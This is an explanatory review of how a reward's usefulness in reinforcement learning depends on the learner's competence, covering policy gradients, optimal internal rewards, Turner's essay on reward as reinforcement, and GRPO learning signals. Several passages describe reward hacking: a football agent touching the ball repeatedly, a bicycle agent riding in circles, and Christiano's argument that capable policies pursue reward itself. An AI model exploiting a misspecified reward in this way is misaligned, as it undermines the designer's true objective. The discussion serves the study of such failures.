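# Whether the usefulness of a reward function depends on the competence of the policy that learns from it

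## What it means for a reward to be useful to a learner

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The method has produced programs that play games and control robots, and it is now a standard stage in building large language models. For a language model, an attempt is a written answer, and the score comes from an automatic checker or from a reward model, a trained network that scores outputs in place of a human judge.

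Whether a reward is good or bad may depend on the learner. People usually judge a reward by whether it is correct, meaning that the behaviour with the highest reward is the one the designer wanted, and this test doesn't take the learner into account. Suppose a reward is 1 for a complete, valid proof and 0 for anything else. It is hard to think of a more correct reward for theorem proving. But if a program never completes a proof, it gets 0 on every attempt, and the training algorithm can't use the reward to rank the failed attempts. A program that completes one proof in ten could learn a good deal from the same reward.

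### How a reward changes a policy

A learner's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation, or state, s. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the attempt, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route has a slightly higher return (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The value of a state is the average return the policy collects from there on. (Many algorithms also train a critic, the learner's estimate of that value.) The advantage A(s, a) of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. A positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy's average in that state.

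Policy gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Up to a constant factor, the rule is

gradient of the expected return = E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the policy's parameters that would make action a more probable, and the advantage sets how far to go in that direction or the opposite one. E is an average over the states and actions that the policy produces, and the policy also supplies the baseline for the advantage. Two policies that train on the same reward will therefore get different updates from the first step. The formula alone does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter.

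### The true objective and the training reward

The reward an algorithm trains on (the training reward) often differs from what the designer wants achieved (the true objective). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the usual reason: the designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down exactly, so the learner optimises an approximation, such as a network fitted to people's choices between answers.

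Rewards can also be sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, or dense, meaning the learner is rewarded along the way. The corridor task in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) is a good running example. The learner can step left, step right or pick something up, and it must collect a key and then walk to the far end within 30 steps. The reward is about as sparse as possible, since the learner earns 10 for arriving with the key and 0 for everything else.

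The common remedy is a shaping reward, which adds reward for intermediate progress to the task reward. Shaping can backfire, although one family, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. In Murphy's example, a football-playing program rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it over and over instead of playing the match. The ball-touching bonus makes the reward misspecified, meaning that it ranks some behaviour differently from the true objective. Training on a misspecified reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the training reward goes up while the true objective goes down, but it doesn't have to. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple class of policies that wrong scores have a negligible effect over a fixed stretch of training if they fall on outputs the starting policy hardly ever produces. The harm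 from a wrong reward therefore also depends on the policy that learns from it.

### Usefulness as a function of four things

Let J(π) be how well policy π does on the true objective. The usefulness of a reward R is then

U(R; π, L, B) = J(π′) − J(π)

where π′ is the policy that algorithm L produces when it starts from π and trains on R for a budget B of steps or samples. Training uses R, but the yardstick on both sides of the minus sign is the true objective. The policy π is an argument of this function on the same footing as R. The question is how much U moves when π changes, and whether the move can be large enough to turn the ranking of two rewards around.

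The informativeness criterion of Devidze and colleagues also updates the learner's current policy on a candidate reward and scores the result on the underlying task, but it does not subtract the starting score. This doesn't affect comparisons between two rewards for one learner, since the same number would be subtracted from both, but it matters a great deal when comparing two learners given the same reward. Devidze and colleagues also built a teacher that recomputed the reward as the learner changed, and compared it with rewards fixed in advance. Learners converged faster under the recomputed reward, and in a four-room grid the benefit was more pronounced for a group of learners with five different starting policies than for a single learner that started with a random policy. The environments were tiny and the teacher had access to an optimal policy, so the result demonstrates the idea more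 than it measures how large the benefit would be in practice.

The training budget also affects which reward is more useful. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models and, for comparison, directly on the true objective, using another reward model to represent it because human ratings are expensive. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true objective faster than training on the true objective itself. They connect this to reward variance, which is how widely a reward's scores spread over the outputs the current policy is likely to produce. With enough further training, training on the true objective did better, while under the imperfect reward models the true objective levelled off sooner and could fall. *Repairing Reward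 Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports something similar for a glucose-monitoring task, where a corrected reward worked well at the training length used for the correction but deteriorated when training ran substantially longer. A claim that one reward is more useful than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies L and B.

With those fixed, U still varies with the policy. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes runs on three agent benchmarks with the same reward, algorithm, settings and number of steps. The runs differed only in their starting checkpoint (a saved copy of a model at one stage of its training). On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the gap between better and worse checkpoints widened during training, so U was larger for the better ones. On the other two benchmarks, the gap narrowed without reversing, so U was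 smaller for the better ones.

Some of this variation is a ceiling effect. A policy that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from any reward, so U must shrink as the policy approaches perfect success. Showing that U depends on π is therefore easy, and the interesting claims are about variation that the ceiling cannot explain.

### Three claims, and what would refute them

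In the corridor example, we can add a second reward that is given only for picking up the key. A policy that reaches the far end fairly often but almost never picks up the key scores zero on nearly every attempt under the goal reward, so it has little to learn from. Under the key reward it learns to pick up the key, and its success rate rises because it already wanders to the far end. A policy that always picks up the key but only occasionally reaches the far end gets the same key reward on every attempt, so it can't learn from that reward. It can learn from the goal reward, which distinguishes its good attempts from its bad ones.

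This toy case contains three claims that one can test on real systems.

One claim is that a reward can be uninformative to a weak policy and useful later, meaning that U is close to zero for the weak policy and clearly positive for a stronger one, with the same algorithm and budget. The claim would be false if weak policies gained about as much as strong ones even from sparse, correct rewards, where the effect should be largest. A near-zero U may not support the claim if the weak policy can't learn from any reward, because the cause may be the policy itself (too small a network, for example). A proper test therefore needs another reward from which the same weak policy does learn.

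Another claim is that a reward can help early and then stop helping. In this case, U is positive for an early policy and zero or negative for the later one, even though the later policy still has room to improve. The claim would be false if gains stopped only at the task's ceiling, or only when every other reward had also stopped working. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports an apparent example. The training reward was the model's certainty about its own answers, with no test of whether the code ran correctly. Switching to a test-based reward after 50 steps gave an accuracy of 0.151 on a coding benchmark, compared with 0.154 for training on the test-based reward from the start. The early phase did no visible harm and needed no test cases. Switching later gave substantially worse results, which 40 further steps of test-based training did not repair. But the reward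 was misspecified from the beginning, since a model can be certain of a wrong answer, and the decline may have had nothing to do with the policy's growing competence.

The most important claim is that the better of two rewards can change with competence, so that R₁ beats R₂ for a weak policy and loses to it for a strong one. If rankings stay the same at every level of competence, a designer can choose a reward once, from a leaderboard, and use it for every model. A reward that kept its lead at every level, even if the margin changed, would count against the claim, and if that were the general pattern, the claim would be false. The ranking necessarily reverses when one reward doesn't help weak policies and the other doesn't help strong ones, as in the corridor. It could also reverse between two rewards that both help at every level.

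Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that the ranking of two rewards by usefulness can depend on the starting policy. They construct two rewards and two families of starting policies such that each reward works quickly for a different family and arbitrarily slowly for the other. But all the starting policies in their proof have the same expected score on the true objective, so neither family is more competent in the ordinary sense. The families differ in which good answer they have a real chance of producing. The theorem therefore leaves open whether the ranking also depends on competence.

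Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to satisfy two constraints at once, giving it either half a point for each constraint or one point only for satisfying both. When the model began much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could leave it stuck satisfying only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it to satisfy both. When it began about equally good at the two, both rewards tended to work. This comparison has a similar gap because it changed the constraints but kept the same model, rather than comparing a weak learner with a strong one.

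### Competence has more than one measure

All three claims require a way to tell which of two policies is more competent. The obvious measure is the pass rate, the probability that one sampled attempt succeeds, or the related pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Competence can also be measured by the states a policy reaches. In the corridor, a policy that always fetches the key and then stands still has a pass rate of zero, as does a policy that never leaves the starting square, but the first is much nearer to success. A third measure is what a policy could attain with further training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, call this reachability and define it as the highest expected performance that any procedure from an allowed set can achieve from a checkpoint within a fixed budget. Two of their checkpoints had equal accuracy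 but very different prospects for further training.

These measures can give conflicting results. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared the same base model for reinforcement learning in different ways, then trained each version identically with a reward for correct final answers. One preparation trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Another used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and the stronger model supplies probabilities for each next word. They ran the experiment once each with a text model and a model that also takes images. The scores are benchmark averages.

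| Setting | Preparation | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 36.48 | 51.90 | 15.42 |
| Text | Imitation | 37.75 | 47.48 | 9.73 |
| Text | On-policy distillation | 37.02 | 59.18 | 22.16 |
| Text and images | None | 58.83 | 61.68 | 2.85 |
| Text and images | Imitation | 52.90 | 61.33 | 8.43 |
| Text and images | On-policy distillation | 60.66 | 63.02 | 2.36 |

In the text setting, the policy with the highest starting score finished last. Sampling more attempts would not have revealed the difference between the unprepared and distilled models either. The unprepared model solved 18.4% of a set of diagnostic problems with one attempt and 80.4% with 64, while the distilled model solved 19.3% and 80.0%. In the setting with images, the policies finished in the same order they started, and the weakest policy gained the most.

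*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compares checkpoints from different stages of a model's initial training and finds that a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally goes with a higher pass@k after it. The two results are compatible. Checkpoints from different stages can differ widely, whereas the three text policies of Dong and colleagues started within 1.3 points of each other, so a coarse measure can rank the checkpoints correctly and still fail to rank the policies. The finding also concerns final pass@k, whereas U is a gain. Final levels would follow starting levels even if every policy gained the same amount.

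Gains are harder to predict. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which individual problems a model would improve on. A combination of all the signals available before training correlated with the actual gains at only 0.33 for one base model and 0.17 for another. The gains of a single existing checkpoint, trained from the same base model in a different family of runs, predicted them better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34.

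That makes attainable performance an attractive measure of competence, but attainable performance minus present performance is U for the best allowed procedure. It is therefore circular to conclude that a reward is more useful to more competent policies if their competence was measured by training on that same reward.

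## Reward as a statement of the goal and reward as a teaching tool

A reward usually serves as both a statement of what the designer wants and the signal that the learner trains on. The function U separates these two roles, so a designer can ask which training reward gets the best result from a particular learner. That reward need not be the true objective.

### The optimal reward problem

In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this question into an optimisation problem. They began from a puzzle about animals. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, yet animals also explore and play for no immediate benefit. Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution built in these rewards because animals that learn from them end up reproducing more. For an artificial agent, the designer takes evolution's place. The designer measures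 success with an objective reward (the true objective) and gives the agent an internal reward to learn or plan from (the training reward). The best internal reward is

R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ F(h) ], with h drawn from ⟨A(R), M⟩

A(R) is the agent A running on internal reward R, and M is its environment. h is the full history of their interaction over the agent's lifetime, and F(h) is that history's score under the objective reward. 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer will consider, and R* is the best of them. The internal reward affects the score only through the agent's behaviour. If 𝓡 includes the objective reward, then R* can't do worse than the objective reward, by definition, so the interesting question is when it does better and by how much.

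F differs from U in two ways. First, the agent A includes everything about the learner, such as its algorithm, how far ahead it plans, and its starting policy. Second, F counts what the agent earns while learning, whereas U measures only the final policy.

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 20,000 steps in a grid with two boxes, which contain food only during the second half of its life. Success is the amount of food eaten, so nothing the agent does in the first half counts directly. The researchers tried 54,000 internal reward functions. The best one favoured opening boxes even when the agent got nothing to eat, so the agent had learned to reach and open them by the time food appeared.

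### Why only a limited agent can gain

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a separate internal reward helps because agents are limited. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The designer cares only about the objective reward that the agent's behaviour earns. The internal reward is a setting that the designer can choose freely.
2. An unbounded agent is the best of all possible rules for turning histories into actions. If its internal reward is the objective reward, it already earns as much as any agent could, so no other reward can improve it.
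3. In practice designers choose from a much smaller set of agents, because (for example) deeper planning costs too much computation. A bounded agent of this kind may fall short when it pursues the objective reward.
4. A different internal reward makes the same bounded agent behave differently, and the new behaviour may earn more objective reward than the old.

It follows that a reward other than the designer's own can help a bounded agent but not an unbounded one. Sorg and colleagues worded the claim about unbounded agents as a conjecture, while *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) states it outright. The claim is nearly true by definition if "unbounded" means optimal.

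The fourth step is less secure. As Sorg points out, an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others too, but the same limit can hurt its performance more under one reward than under another. An agent that plans three steps ahead can't see a meal five steps away, but it can see that it hasn't visited the next square for a while. If going to neglected squares tends to bring meals into view, the agent will eat more when it is also rewarded for visiting them. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a reward exists for a given agent and environment.

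### The worm experiments

Sorg and colleagues tested this on a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid, where each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm sits at the closed end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The bird learns a model of the grid from experience, uses it to look a fixed number of steps ahead, and takes the action with the highest predicted internal reward. Looking eight steps ahead is always enough to foresee a meal.

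The internal reward was a weighted sum of a term for eating and a term for novelty. The novelty term was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights for each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the choice of reward made no difference, and at depths of 8 and above no internal reward beat the objective reward. At the depths in between, the best internal reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further.

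The reward helped only the birds with intermediate planning depths. These are the informative cases, because these birds can use a reward and still have room to improve. A bird with planning depth 0 acts at random whatever its reward is, so no reward could have helped it. A bird with depth 8 is already optimal, so its lack of gain is a ceiling effect.

A second experiment gave the bird a faulty picture of the world instead of a short planning horizon. It could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it saw the worm only when standing on the same square. Its model also took no account of which corridors it had just checked. These are the results over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials:

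| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Faulty model, objective reward | 0.0086 |
| Faulty model, best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The objective reward, which counts worms, was an entirely correct statement of the goal, but the bird did far worse with it than by moving at random. Its model predicted worms wherever it had found them before, so it kept returning to the same place. The best internal reward had a weight of 0.989 on novelty and only 0.147 on eating. The model was still just as wrong, but the reward for novelty was strong enough to get the bird out of the corridor.

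In a third experiment, the bird couldn't tell apart two locations in a dark room. The best internal reward penalised the bird for visiting places where its model predicted badly, and with it the bird caught 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 13.8. The same reward also worked in a different grid, where a fan blew the bird backwards. The bird caught 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps there, compared with 33.5 under the objective reward and 80.6 under a reward tuned for that grid. This is some evidence that the reward was matched to the agent's weakness and not just to one environment, although two small grids are weak evidence.

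Not all the results support the idea that the best reward changes with ability. Sorg and colleagues also varied how finely a learner could represent the states of a two-link swinging arm. A reward based on the height of the arm's tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and roughly the same reward was best at all of them. So an agent's limitation can become more or less severe without changing which reward is best.

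These experiments also don't count the computation used to find the reward, a search that took many simulated lifetimes. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) object that the designer could have used that computation for deeper planning. They therefore split a fixed amount of computing time per decision between planning and searching for a better reward. This did better than using all the time for planning, both in simple tasks and in the board game Othello.

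### A limit that training removes

A bird that plans three steps ahead will still plan three steps ahead after a million steps of experience, so its internal reward can stay the same. In the worm experiments, Sorg deliberately measured long-run performance and ignored the speed of learning. A policy that is weak at the start of training is different, because training is meant to remove the weakness. The worm results therefore don't show that weak policies need different rewards from strong ones.

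Sorg also ran an experiment in which the main obstacle was limited learning time. An agent in a 6 × 6 grid can eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Eating worms is easy, because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To get a fish, it must carry a worm around several barriers without eating it. The agent starts with no knowledge, and Sorg looked for the best internal reward for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps.

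The best reward led the agent to eat worms in lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, and to fish in lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and then more time to make up for the worms it had missed. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward function gave a high reward for worms and penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's own preferences.

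The ranking of the two rewards does reverse, but competence did not cause this, because every agent began equally ignorant and only the length of its life changed. The reversal also depends on counting food eaten during learning. Judged by U, the fishing reward is already better once the agent has had about 12,000 steps to learn. Still, the experiment suggests how competence could matter. With a lifetime of 20,000 steps, a beginner does better with the worm reward. Sorg did not compare this beginner with an agent that could already fish at the start, but such an agent would presumably do better with the fishing reward, since it would not have to spend 12,000 steps learning.

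Part of the argument about bounded agents also applies to learners that improve. An optimal agent gains nothing from replacing the objective reward, and it may do worse unless the change is potential-based shaping. If it maximises a mixture of worms and novelty, it can at best catch as many worms as it would by maximising worms alone. So if training brings a policy close to optimal, any advantage of a different reward must eventually disappear. The argument doesn't establish how soon this happens, and a policy can be very capable while still far from optimal.

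A designer can also keep choosing the reward in this way as the agent changes. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis adjusted the internal reward during the agent's life, in whatever direction increased the objective reward. In a version of the worm task where six steps of planning were enough to see every worm, this helped agents that planned fewer steps ahead but not the one that planned six. They also gave some agents a permanently false map with no walls between the corridors. These agents eventually reached optimal performance too, but took more than ten times as long to learn as agents with a correct model. Their internal reward had a separate adjustable number for every combination of observation and action, which is enough to produce any policy. A reward this flexible hardly describes a goal any more, and is closer to a way of directly setting the agent's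 behaviour.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simple case where a teacher changes the reward as the policy changes. The learner always takes an action with the highest immediate reward and picks at random among ties. It starts by choosing among all actions at random, so the teacher gives the lowest possible reward to the worst action and the highest possible reward to all the others. The learner then drops the worst action. In the next round the teacher also gives the lowest reward to the second worst action, and so on. Devidze and colleagues prove that this learner reaches the target behaviour in a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions. However, a fixed reward that was high only for the best action would teach it in one round, so the proof shows that the teacher's method works, but not that changing the reward is better than keeping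 a well-chosen one.

### Reward as reinforcement

Singh, Sorg and their colleagues separate the designer's goal from the agent's reward, but they still describe the agent as trying to maximise its reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) questions that description. The essay deals with policies trained by policy gradients and comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

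Turner begins with the effect of reward on a network during training. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour, which makes the policy more likely to act that way in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. It strengthens a computation about the button only if that computation contributed to the robot's decision. The policy gradient rule fits this description, since reward enters the rule only through the advantage and the rule does not require the policy to represent reward.

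Turner concludes that trained policies probably won't have reward as their main goal, and that a reward is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a measure of how good an outcome is. The second conclusion matters more here, and it can hold even if the first is wrong.

Turner gives the example of teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs. The trainer gives the dog a treat when its front paws come slightly off the ground. The trainer doesn't care about this for its own sake, but the treat helps build the movement that standing requires. The reward misstates the goal, but for a dog that has never stood up, it is much more useful than a treat for standing, which the dog would never earn. Once the dog can stand, the same treat could teach it to stop halfway.

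Convergence theorems for reinforcement learning algorithms guarantee that a learner that explores enough will end up with the best policy for its reward. Turner argues that the theorems assume far more exploration than any real learner does. A robot, for example, would soon destroy itself if it tried every action at least once. Without that exploration, the result depends on which actions the learner happens to try, and therefore on the policy it starts with.

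### When the literal content matters again

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that this changes as policies become more capable. A policy that understands the world well can work out which actions will bring reward. Christiano expects a policy that acts on this knowledge to score higher than one that just tries to do the task, so training should favour it over time. The exact content of the reward then matters a great deal. If the reward is for lifted paws, a policy like this will lift its paws and never bother to stand. (This would be a form of reward hacking.)

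A learner need not be very capable to exploit its reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward on each approach without ever arriving. Sorg attributes this to the lack of a matching penalty for riding away. The agent could exploit the reward without understanding it, because it only had to come across circling during training.

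Designers can also create a teaching reward by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites research in which people giving feedback to a learner often compared an action with the best one available, rather than judging how much immediate reward it deserved. A reward model fitted to such feedback may encode how to reach the goal instead of the goal itself. If a designer treats this reward as the goal and has an agent maximise it, the agent may do badly.

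Turner replies that training selects for anything that goes along with reward, not only for the pursuit of reward. If a robot gets reward exactly when it puts rubbish away, a policy that wants tidy rooms scores as well as one that wants reward. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet most people don't aim for it. Turner also expects policies to learn to care about the task first. A capable policy that wants tidy rooms would then have a reason to leave the reward button alone, since pressing it could change what it wants.

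Christiano answered that this works only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, gave the example of training on human ratings, where a policy can nearly always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward may not be decisive, because other features of training, such as regularisation (a built-in preference for some solutions over others), can favour a different policy.

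This exchange included no experiments, so it can't settle how often capable policies come to pursue reward for its own sake. If the reward and the task agree on everything the policy does, training on that reward can't distinguish a policy that pursues the reward from one that pursues the task. If they disagree in situations the policy can reach, the size of the difference and the length of training both matter. A more capable policy can probably reach more of these situations, so a reward that was harmless for a less capable policy may become harmful as the policy improves.

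In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, in which the learner doesn't plan with a model of its environment. The worm-eating birds, by contrast, choose each action by calculating how much internal reward it will bring, so they pursue exactly what their reward specifies from the first step.

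## Why a correct reward can teach a weak policy nothing

Suppose a reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the checker never makes a mistake. The reward then matches the true objective exactly, so a capable policy has no error to exploit. But how much a policy can learn from this reward depends on how often the policy already succeeds, as in the earlier example of theorem proving.

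### The size of the learning signal

Let p be the policy's pass rate on one problem. The reward R is always 0 or 1, so R² = R, and its variance under the policy is

Var(R) = E[R²] − E[R]² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and it falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

The policy gradient contains the same factor. The average reward is p, so a right answer has an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong answer has an advantage of −p. Right answers make up a fraction p of the attempts and wrong answers the other 1 − p. Putting these numbers into the policy gradient rule gives

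gradient = p(1 − p) · (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ is the average of ∇ log π over right answers and μ₋ is its average over wrong ones. The bracket is the direction that makes right answers more likely at the expense of wrong ones. It normally stays within bounds, so it can't make up for a tiny factor in front. *ABC* (2026) works through the simplest case, a policy with one parameter that chooses between a right and a wrong action. There the bracket equals 1 and the gradient is exactly p(1 − p).

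The gradient can be small even when there is much to gain, because it measures the effect of a small change in the policy. If a right answer has a probability of 0.001, making it 10% more likely raises the average reward by only 0.0001.

### Groups in which every attempt fails

The formula averages over everything the policy might do, while a real algorithm sees only a few attempts. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method for training language models with automatic checkers, works as follows:

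1. The current policy writes K answers to the same problem.
2. The checker scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and uses the result as the advantage, so it needs no critic. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, but some variants leave this out.
4. The algorithm applies the policy gradient rule with these advantages.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the 16 attempts contribute nothing to the update. The same happens if all 16 are right.

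For independent attempts, the chance that all K succeed is p^K and the chance that all K fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is therefore

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

*CoScale-RL* (2026) multiplies this by K to get the average number of attempts that contribute to the gradient. For K = 16:

| Pass rate | Reward variance | All fail | All pass | Mixed | Attempts that contribute |
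|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 98.4% | about 0 | 1.6% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 85.1% | about 0 | 14.9% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 18.5% | about 0 | 81.5% | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002% | 0.002% | 99.997% | 16.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 0 | 85.1% | 14.9% | 2.4 |

At a pass rate of 0.001, the policy would have to visit a problem about 63 times, on average, to get one mixed group.

Dividing by the standard deviation helps a little, raising the advantage of a single success among 16 attempts from 0.94 to 3.87. But *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the expected signal still shrinks in proportion to the success probability p when p is small, because successes are so rare.

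Larger groups widen the range of useful problems. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the pass rates at which the share of wasted groups stays below a chosen limit. For a limit of one in ten, the range is about 25% to 75% for groups of 8, 13% to 87% for groups of 16, and 3.5% to 96.5% for groups of 64. At a pass rate of 5%, every attempt fails in about 44% of groups of 16, but in only about 4% of groups of 64.

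### Slow learning with exact gradients

More attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds, but they don't remove the factor p(1 − p) from the gradient. Even with the exact gradient, which unlimited attempts would give, the two-action policy's parameter would rise at the rate p(1 − p), and its pass rate at p²(1 − p)². If we measure training time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, going from a pass rate of 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 13 units. Starting from 0.001 takes about 1,013 units, about 1,000 of them before the pass rate reaches 0.1.

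In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind. Their Theorem 1 covers any bounded reward and any policy that, like a language model, picks each piece of its output with a softmax (the usual way to turn a network's raw scores into probabilities). The time T needed to raise the expected score by a fixed amount satisfies

T ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

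V is the variance of the training reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant C depends on the size of the gain, the maximum output length, how sensitive the network is to its parameters, and the strength of any penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The bound applies to gains in both the true objective and the training reward. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time increases by a factor of 10.

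*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) showed that the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the reward's variance. Training therefore starts slowly when the variance is small, but under this bound alone it could still speed up soon afterwards. The proof builds on this result and rules out an early speed-up by showing that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

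The theorem gives only a minimum training time. In the two-action example, lowering the pass rate from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the variance by a factor of 90 and makes training take 76 times as long, but it raises the theorem's minimum by a factor of only about 4.5. High variance also doesn't guarantee fast learning. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so it doesn't account for the policy failing to sample a success.

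Raising the learning rate or multiplying all the rewards by a large number increases every prompt's contribution to the shared update, so a prompt with low variance still has little influence on it. In the 2023 experiments, neither higher learning rates nor Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales the gradient of the whole batch, solved the problem.

The 2023 work also tested whether slow learning comes from a flat landscape, where the exact gradient is tiny, or from a failure to find good outputs. Learning was still extremely slow in controlled experiments that removed insufficient exploration as a possible cause. In a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, three had many prompts whose rewards had near-zero variance and a poor average, and reinforcement learning did little for those prompts. A short phase of imitation training beforehand helped a lot. For some datasets, imitating good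 answers to 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them. The reward function stayed the same but became more useful because the policy had changed.

The 2025 experiments compared seven rewards on one language model. The variance of each reward under the starting policy had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in that reward after one pass through the data, and 0.83 with the rise in the true objective. One of the seven ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them scores that were close together. The true objective rose much more slowly under this reward than under several less accurate ones. Seven rewards are a small sample, but this one separates the two obstacles well. The policy was producing answers with different scores all along, so it had not failed to find anything, and the differences were just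 too small to teach it quickly.

When a policy rarely earns a pass-or-fail reward, most groups of its attempts contain no success, and even a perfect average over all groups would give a small gradient.

### How much all-fail groups matter in practice

The share of problems that a model never solves depends on the model and the problem set. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in another set, and it solved fewer than half of them even once.

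Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, examined whether all-fail problems, those on which every attempt fails, go with worse results. They trained models with two variants of GRPO, one stronger than the other, and recorded the share of all-fail problems at a series of checkpoints. To keep general improvement during training from driving the result, they divided each variant's test score at each checkpoint by the higher of the two scores. The correlation between the share of all-fail problems and this relative score was −0.86.

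This evidence is weaker than it looks because a better policy solves more problems, so it will have fewer all-fail groups even if those groups don't harm training. The data points also come from only two training methods, and successive checkpoints of one run are not independent.

Experiments that change only what happens after an all-fail group are more convincing. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO whenever a group contained a success. When every attempt failed, it instead trained the model to match the word probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself that had seen the correct solution. Average accuracy in four scientific subjects was 70.31%, compared with 56.67% for GRPO alone. So the model was large enough to learn from problems on which the reward taught it nothing. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GRPO, which doesn't use the solutions.

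*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this difficulty by using only the model's own mistakes. When every attempt in a group failed, the model tried again with its earlier wrong answers listed in the prompt as answers to avoid. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 5.02 points over GRPO. Retrying without the list was 7.29 points worse than retrying with it, and about 2 points worse than ordinary GRPO, so extra attempts alone evidently don't always help.

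### Starting partway through a solution

Another approach keeps the same reward but changes where the attempt begins. A model that can't solve a problem from scratch may be able to finish a solution if it is given the first half. The reward still checks only the final answer, but now some attempts succeed and others fail.

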